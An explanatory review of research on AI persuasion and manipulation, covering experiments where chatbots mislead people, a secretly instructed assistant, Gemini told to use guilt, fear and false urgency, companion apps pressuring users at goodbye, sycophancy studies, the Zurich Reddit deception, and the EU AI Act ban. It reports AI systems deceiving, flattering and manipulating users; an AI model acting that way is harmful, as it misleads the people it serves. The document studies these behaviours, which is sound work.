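| Nobody | 70.2 per cent | 70.2 per cent |

Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading people, and its dishonest advice cost them money. Its advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became much less likely to follow its advice afterwards. This gives people some protection against a dishonest chatbot they use repeatedly, but only if they know the right answer to begin with. In a follow-up, another model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall advantage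 over humans, though it still misled people more successfully than the earlier human persuaders had.

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude succeeded partly because its language was confident, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The debating experiments don't support this as a general explanation, because the AI systems there used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

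### Is it manipulation?

Giving someone true and relevant facts is close to the definition of rational persuasion. If a chatbot uses good evidence to correct someone who believes the moon landing was faked, the size of the effect is no reason to object.

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose matters as much as getting its facts right, because accurate facts can still mislead. A chatbot arguing for a new airport could list twenty real benefits and leave out the noise. Someone who knows it is arguing one side can allow for this, as a juror does with a barrister, but someone who takes it for a neutral assistant can't. That person has been misled about what kind of conversation they are having, even if every sentence is correct.

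Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. Both would be ordinary reasoning. But people may also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims, and a persuader who relied on that would be exploiting a mental shortcut. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade quickly, so it is mild evidence that the listeners were thinking that the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' effect.

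False claims are a clearer case, because they mislead people whether or not anybody meant them to. A model that runs out of good evidence and uses bad evidence instead may not be lying in the usual sense, but the company or campaign that asked for as many facts as possible is still responsible for checking them. Most of the conversations in these experiments probably mixed true and false claims, since a typical one contained several true claims and about one false one. A chatbot can also use flattery, guilt or false urgency, but how often it does so and whether these tactics work are separate questions.

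### The dispute over personal data

The 2025 study offers little support for the fear, common since Cambridge Analytica, that a persuader with enough personal data could find exactly the right words for each voter. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64, which is about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary conversation. No method added more than 1 point.

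Salvi's experiment is compatible with this finding. GPT-4 did well there with personal details, but its opponents were human debaters. Measuring what the data adds requires comparing the same model with and without it. In a study this large, that comparison detected a gain too small to matter much in a single conversation.

Every conversation is also tailored to some extent, because the chatbot responds to what the person says. If a woman says she opposes a rent cap because her mother lets out a flat, the chatbot can answer that point without buying data about her. Most of the advantage of a tailored message may come from what people volunteer. That would explain why adding a profile helps so little, and the small effect measured for profiles would then understate how much the chatbots adapted to each person.

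Participants in these studies had no long history of confiding in the chatbot. Commercial assistants can draw on months of earlier conversations, and their users may trust them more than they would trust a stranger in a survey. Personal data could also help a campaign choose whom to talk to, as it did for Working America's canvassers, even if it barely improves what the chatbot says.

### Votes, petitions and money

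People's views of a candidate are harder to change than their views on rail fares. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that after three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate was 2 or 3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on supporters.

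The same team ran similar experiments during the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The ballot measure experiment produced a shift of at least 10 points. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigning works better when voters have no party label to guide them. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know", since the researchers had instructed every chatbot to stick to facts.

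Vargiu and Nai compare these results with the effect of political advertising, which they put at less than one percentage point of the vote. But these results are points on a rating scale, recorded minutes after a conversation, and a 2-point rise might change very few votes if most people move from 10 to 12 or from 85 to 87. The rise does suggest that a conversation has more effect than an advertisement in similar conditions, but it can't be used to work out how many seats or states would change hands.

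People may also say they have changed their minds because they think the researchers want to hear it. This is less of a problem in experiments that measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get participants to sign real British petitions and had sizeable effects on signing. In the 2026 debating study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased donations by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 7p. Effects on opinions and on actions don't always go together, and the conversations richest in facts were less effective at producing political action than at changing opinions.

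The same project has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The small effect that remained is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers, because it had lasted for months. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

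### Eight weeks in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. To study people who hadn't, Velez and colleagues built a working AI assistant with web search and voice input, and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal service, a randomly chosen group got a version with secret instructions. Whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the assistant was to argue against the person's existing view of it.

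The researchers had picked a topic that few people hold firm views on and that relates to work, money and AI itself. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. By the end, 40 per cent of the group had still not seen a mention.

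Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the other participants then had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same topic, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation gained 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign gained an estimated 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

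Lack of exposure explains only part of this difference. The estimated effect on people who received a hidden argument was 0.068, still far below 0.36. The hidden mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers asked for opinions immediately after it, while a hidden argument might have come weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40 per cent of its original size within a month, as GPT-4o's roughly did in the 2025 study, it would be about 0.14, still four times the effect of the hidden campaign.

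People who used the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the public quickly found out. A chatbot is also less persuasive when people see it as partisan, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. But researchers haven't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

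The experiment tested one cautious set of instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. On the other hand, participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers would expect even smaller effects with a more familiar issue or in the middle of an election.

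### When people start the conversation themselves

Sceptics think getting people's attention will remain the main obstacle, and Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part by comparison. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but one might expect a far larger one from a chatbot that out-argues world champions. A campaign's opponents can also buy the same technology, and Lin's chatbots persuaded people in both directions.

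Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion seen in studies hasn't translated to the real world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman technology, we should be able to see it working. This is a good argument against very large effects on very large numbers of people, but a poor one against small effects, which would be invisible in an election result without a control group, as they were with Cambridge Analytica. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some campaigns now use AI to text voters, sometimes to persuade them, but we can't infer from this what effect the texts have.

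The best reply to the sceptics is that people who ask a chatbot a question are already paying attention to it. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to survey figures in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Some chatbots recommended candidates before the 2026 midterm elections, and some got basic facts about voting wrong.

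Political questions, however, are a small part of what people ask AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. The people who ask are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to be harder to persuade.

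Even a small share of users can be many people when hundreds of millions use chatbots every week. The eight-week experiment is also weak evidence about this group, because it tested brief remarks on a subject users had seldom raised. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates gets a full answer to a question she cares about, and she may be undecided. If the answer were slanted, her situation would be closer to the open conversation that moved people by 21 percentage points, except that she wouldn't know the chatbot was arguing for one side.

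## Manipulative tactics in AI systems and their measured effects

AI systems sometimes use manipulative tactics even when nobody asks them to, but there is little evidence that these tactics persuade people better than ordinary one-sided argument. Researchers have measured some narrower effects well. A companion chatbot can keep people talking for an extra minute or so after they say goodbye, and people in a quarrel are less willing to apologise if a chatbot takes their side than if it tells them they are in the wrong. The most serious claims, that chatbots have driven users to delusion or suicide, rest mostly on individual cases, which can't show how often this happens.

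### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion on a subject from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and then rated their opinion again. Some considered a public policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. Others divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky, or chose between two fictional health supplements, one fast-acting and one gentler.

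About a third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one side. In half of these conversations, they also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

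A second AI model then searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning the user against another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a persuasive goal. If each reply had the same, independent chance of containing a tactic, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one about 84 per cent of the time with the instructions and 37 per cent with only the goal. The goal itself seems to make tactics more common. In simulated conversations with no human participants, they appeared in 22.3 per cent of replies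 when the model had only a persuasive goal, but in 1.9 per cent when its task was to help the user decide.

These rates are approximate. The model used to find tactics matched experts' judgements on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched human reviewers' on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult cases. Experts and lay reviewers also disagreed with each other about, for example, what counted as an appeal to fear rather than a fair warning.

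The participants' responses varied by subject:

| Outcome | Read cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up some of a bonus to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
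| Finance: view became much stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested some of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: view became much stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: gave up some of a bonus for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The percentages for changing sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot, and the percentages for stronger views cover everyone else.

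On policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but made no significant difference to any outcome. They may still have had a moderate advantage in getting people to change sides, since the margin of error includes one of up to about nine points. Both chatbots did better than the cards on opinions and petitions, though not clearly on donations.

The effects were largest in finance, where the chatbot instructed to manipulate was significantly better at strengthening people's views. In health, the chatbot given only a goal was no better than the cards at changing minds and worse at strengthening views. It persuaded 41 per cent of the people who disagreed with it to change sides, compared with 55 per cent when it was instructed to manipulate.

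That 14-point gap is the study's best evidence that telling a chatbot to manipulate can work, but manipulative tactics may not have caused it. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Participants also found the health chatbot unusually dull. When it had no instructions to manipulate, they rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the policy chatbot. When it had them, its rating rose to 3.3. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to its script, so the extra instructions may have given it more to say.

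The comparison with the cards can't isolate the effect of manipulation either, because a conversation also adds other things, such as answers to questions. The researchers therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that in finance, people may have followed more of the chatbot's recommendations because the conversation helped them understand the funds.

People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. But the researchers did not assign these tactics at random. A model might appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

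The study also doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off. People who invested their bonus believed that it could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing would have increased the bonus by an average of 17 per cent. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure, but this comparison included people who had only read cards, so it doesn't show that Indians are more or less vulnerable to AI.

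### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent of users said goodbye instead of just closing the app.

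The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as "You're leaving already?" or a plea not to abandon the companion.

| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
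| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31 per cent. The tactic is common at either rate, at least in short conversations with an AI playing the user, but the companies may not have planned it. Several of the apps offer millions of characters, many created by users, and a clingy reply may come from a character someone wrote to be clingy. A company that keeps such characters is still responsible for their effect on its customers, even if it didn't design the pressure.

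To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics. People who got the polite reply stayed, on average, for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective tactic was to say, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got this reply stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics, which included guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

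The paper's headline result is that such farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×". The ratio is large because almost nobody replied to the polite goodbye, and the most effective tactic added about 80 seconds. Some of that gain may have little to do with manipulation, since the polite goodbye ended the conversation while the teasing farewell told users there was more to come. A fairer control would have been a companion that added one useful remark without teasing.

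The reasons people gave for staying are stronger evidence of manipulation than the extra time they spent. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while the more forceful tactics made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

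In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the company behind the app. Guilt and physical restraint made them much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The "one more thing" message did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics but little reason to avoid the most effective one. None of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day or whether the extra time harmed them.

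### Chatbots that take the user's side

A chatbot can flatter users even if nobody designed it to. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so models can learn to agree too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it praised almost anything they said.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

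The advice figures count only replies that clearly took a side, typically fewer than a third of them. For the Reddit posts, the models had to choose between two verdicts, according to the 2025 preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, so a model that guessed at random would also have sided with half of the posters. The Reddit result shows that the models often missed wrongdoing that readers had recognised, but not that a tendency to please users was the cause.

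The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In related experiments, participants read a single reply about an imagined conflict and then wrote to the other person. Half of those who got a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

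According to the preprint, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared support with condemnation. The flattering chatbot may have made people stubborn, or the hostile one may have made them contrite, and without a group that talked to nobody we can't tell how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral baseline and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. We also can't tell who was misled about a real quarrel, because some of the people the chatbot condemned had presumably done nothing wrong.

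Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, added the missing comparison group, people who didn't chat with an AI. They gave 1,500 participants decisions of 30 kinds, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to divide an investment. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary AI model, some chatted with a more flattering version, and the rest went straight to the decision. If flattery hardens people's views, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart after a chat than without one.

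The ordinary chatbot flattered users, giving 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet it brought the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. The chatbot seems to have helped by supplying information, because people's answers also became slightly more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. The extra-flattering version brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat.

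These findings are more compatible than they first appear. In both studies, more flattery left people more attached to their starting position. But an ordinary chatbot also has information the user lacks, and on an investment problem this can outweigh its bias. It has no such advantage in a quarrel because it has only one side's account. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs, which shows that flattery can still do harm when there are facts to learn.

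It is less clear whether companies profit from flattery. Cheng and colleagues found people 13 per cent more willing to return to a chatbot that supported them, but the comparison was with one that had just called their behaviour unacceptable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that adding flattery to an ordinary model made people enjoy it slightly less and find it less useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that, when discussing opinions, people trusted an objective chatbot less than an ordinary one and felt less respected by it, but rated the ordinary one about the same as two flattering ones. People seem to dislike losing the approval they are used to, but not to want more of it. If so, a company has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, but some reason not to reduce the sycophancy it already shows.

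### A week of real conversations

Experiments with volunteers can't show how often chatbots lead people astray in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models processed the conversations and summarized common patterns.

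The study, most of whose lead authors worked at Anthropic or with academic groups, examined what it calls disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways they wouldn't endorse. Since a transcript rarely shows a person's true values, the study mostly counted conversations with the potential to disempower. For example, it rated a conversation as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or if a user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

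| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

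In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right that they were being stalked or had a divine mission, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Others sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The false belief usually came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it and, after Claude agreed, returned with a bigger claim.

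Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Training a model on such ratings alone would therefore reward it for misleading people convincingly.

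The percentages are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. Claude Opus 4.5, which did the rating, came within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and rating a "moderate" case "severe" counted as a success. Mistakes can also easily outnumber rare events. If the model wrongly flagged signs of a distorted belief in just one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors could account for the entire 0.048 per cent. On the other hand, the study would not count anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude.

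They also found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate. This could reflect changes in Claude, in who used it, in how much users confided, or in who chose to leave a rating.

The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. Someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might have found encouragement on an internet forum if Claude had refused to give it. Researchers can see in the logs that Claude agreed with him, but they can't tell how much less convinced he would have been if it hadn't.

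*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models how a chatbot's agreement might make delusions worse by simulating users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A user who doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic treats its agreement as independent evidence, grows more confident, and gets more agreement. Simulated users who suspect sycophancy fall into this spiral much less often, but some still do. The simulation shows that users don't have to be foolish or unwell to spiral, but it doesn't measure how many real people do.

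### A secret experiment on Reddit

For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users did not know they were in an experiment. Some of the AI accounts posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and some comments used personal details that another model had guessed from a user's earlier posts.

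The forum's users award a point called a delta to a comment that changes their mind. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The comparison was weak in any case. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and many human comments are brief, late or not seriously meant to persuade. Users award deltas publicly, so they may do so partly to reward effort or to be polite. When an account invents a personal history, readers may respond to the supposed experience instead of the argument. The result is compatible with the large effects of AI conversations on political opinions found in laboratory studies, but adds little evidence for them.

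The experiment is much stronger as evidence that someone used manipulation. The users had agreed to debate other people, and the researchers used the accounts to lie to them about who was speaking. Like the readers of Facebook's altered news feeds, the users had no chance to refuse to take part. They suffered a process harm even if no comment changed anybody's mind.

### Delusion, suicide and the courts

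Since 2023, journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose delusions began or worsened during long conversations with chatbots, and several families have blamed chatbots for a relative's suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025 and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

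In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. ChatGPT could have done both, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something harmful in the next.

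The evidence in such cases is far better than in the Judas Priest trial. A chat log contains the timestamped messages in order. It can show whether the user pushed back, whether the chatbot returned to a dangerous subject unprompted, and whether the company's own systems detected the danger. Each user also has a different conversation, so a chatbot's maker can't easily argue, as a record company can, that other people heard the same thing and came to no harm.

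But we can't tell from a log what would have happened without the chatbot. People in distress seek chatbots out. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate of roughly nine per 100,000 a year, some 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would leave behind conversations about their despair. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those cases seldom appear in news reports or lawsuits.

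The families may still be right. In a given case, a chat log combined with medical records and the accounts of people who knew the user may be strong evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm. But even a collection of such cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the similar users who came to no harm.

Companies could learn more about cause without exposing anyone to extra danger. A developer that expects a new version to be safer could release it first to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how often people in each half show signs of delusion or crisis over the following weeks. Suicides might still be too rare to compare, but a difference in the warning signs would be evidence that the change in version caused it, which the log of a single conversation can't provide.

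## Rules against AI manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it is likely to cause significant harm. That condition excludes most of the effects researchers have measured, such as an extra minute of conversation or a change of opinion about a policy. Some American state laws and a set of draft Chinese rules cover cases the Act misses, because they specify how companion chatbots must behave without requiring regulators to prove that a chatbot distorted anyone's decisions.

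### How the EU's ban works

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its ban on manipulation covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". A separate ban protected people vulnerable because of age or disability. The Commission had picked the technique with the weakest evidence that it works. Neither ban would have stopped a chatbot from lying to an ordinary adult or openly using guilt to pressure her.

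The European Parliament filled this gap by adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Parliament's amendments also extended the ban to financial harm and to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The Act's preamble now covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which a ban on subliminal messages would not cover.

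The main ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of these are true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
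4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act protects vulnerable people. It covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require that the system impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, since people in these groups may already find such decisions harder. The system must still have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

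The Act defines few of these terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, try to explain them with examples. For subliminal techniques, the examples include words flashed during a video, quiet voices masked by other sounds, "dream-hacking", and stimuli that human senses cannot detect. Undetectable stimuli would fall below the objective threshold, where there is no compelling evidence of any influence. But the Commission also requires a subliminal technique to be capable of influencing behaviour, so it is hard to see how these stimuli could qualify.

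Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, for example by playing background sounds that make users anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The ban usually won't cover a general chatbot that sometimes makes things up if the company that makes it has warned users and built in safeguards. Those steps are less likely to be enough if the company offers the chatbot for health, education or elections.

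Manipulation can break the rules even if nobody intended it. The European Commission recognises that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data or from users' ratings, which is how chatbots seem to have learned to flatter. But if the manipulation is incidental, a company can defend itself by showing that it took suitable precautions against any likely serious harm.

Authorities borrow a test from consumer law to decide whether behaviour is materially distorted. They ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets, and they don't have to show that it changed anybody's mind. If the system tailors its messages closely to one person, they can consider that person instead. Even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts a decision, which could matter for a chatbot that gives only the facts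 favouring one side.

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to choose. Most of the political chatbots in the laboratory studies would not fully meet this description because they made false claims, but a changed opinion about rail fares isn't a significant harm.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission says the ban covers a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water if one of them could plausibly have a heart attack. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking isn't banned, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. A smoker who wasn't told about the technique may still have suffered a process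 harm, but that isn't enough for the Act to ban the chatbot.

### A hidden flash and a guilty goodbye

Suppose a video app uses AI to choose the best moments to flash "borrow now" for 1/3,000 of a second, hoping users will take out a ruinous loan. The technique is on the Commission's list, the company clearly means to distort people's decisions, and the loan could do serious financial damage. But the case fails because, if nobody can detect the flash, it isn't reasonably likely to make anyone borrow. The Commission tells authorities to judge likely effects by existing scientific knowledge, which supports the company's position.

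The Act differs from the American broadcasting policy of 1974, which condemned hidden messages whether or not they worked. An attempt at manipulation that has no chance of success is probably legal under Article 5. The EU's older audiovisual directive covers some of these attempts, because it bans subliminal advertising on television and video services regardless of its effect.

A longer flash, above the objective threshold, might slightly influence some people who already wanted a loan. The authority would then have a better argument on causation, but still no experiment showing that a flash can sell anything as consequential as a loan. If the message were "buy soup", the case would fail again, even if the flash worked well.

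A companion app might tell a lonely man, whenever he says goodbye, that it will be miserable without him. This technique is manipulative even though he can see it. It may also change what he does, since such farewells briefly kept people from leaving in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. A regulator would have to argue that this appreciably impairs his judgement, and the company could reply that many users recognised the pressure and resented it.

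Showing significant harm is the larger obstacle. Losing half a minute doesn't qualify. Staying up every night, losing his job and no longer seeing his friends probably would, but no experiment has linked such farewells to those consequences. In the European Commission's examples, the ban covers a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It doesn't cover one that is designed to be appealing and engaging but isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency", though the two apps might send identical messages.

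His loneliness doesn't bring him within Article 5(1)(b) either. The Commission excludes loneliness from the protected vulnerabilities because anyone can be lonely, although it accepts that exploiting it may fall under the main ban. If the user were 15, his age would bring him within Article 5(1)(b), and the regulator would not need to show that the app had impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The Commission also considers some risks acceptable for adults but not for children.

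Consumer law may be a better route for the adult. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading and aggressive tactics that could change a customer's decision about a product, and it does not require significant harm. A regulator would still have to show that the farewell was aggressive enough to violate the directive.

### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. The Commission concludes from the size of these fines that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

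The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaking them followed on 2 August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers a year later. It handles systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities, to which anyone can complain, handle most others, including a companion app that runs on another company's model.

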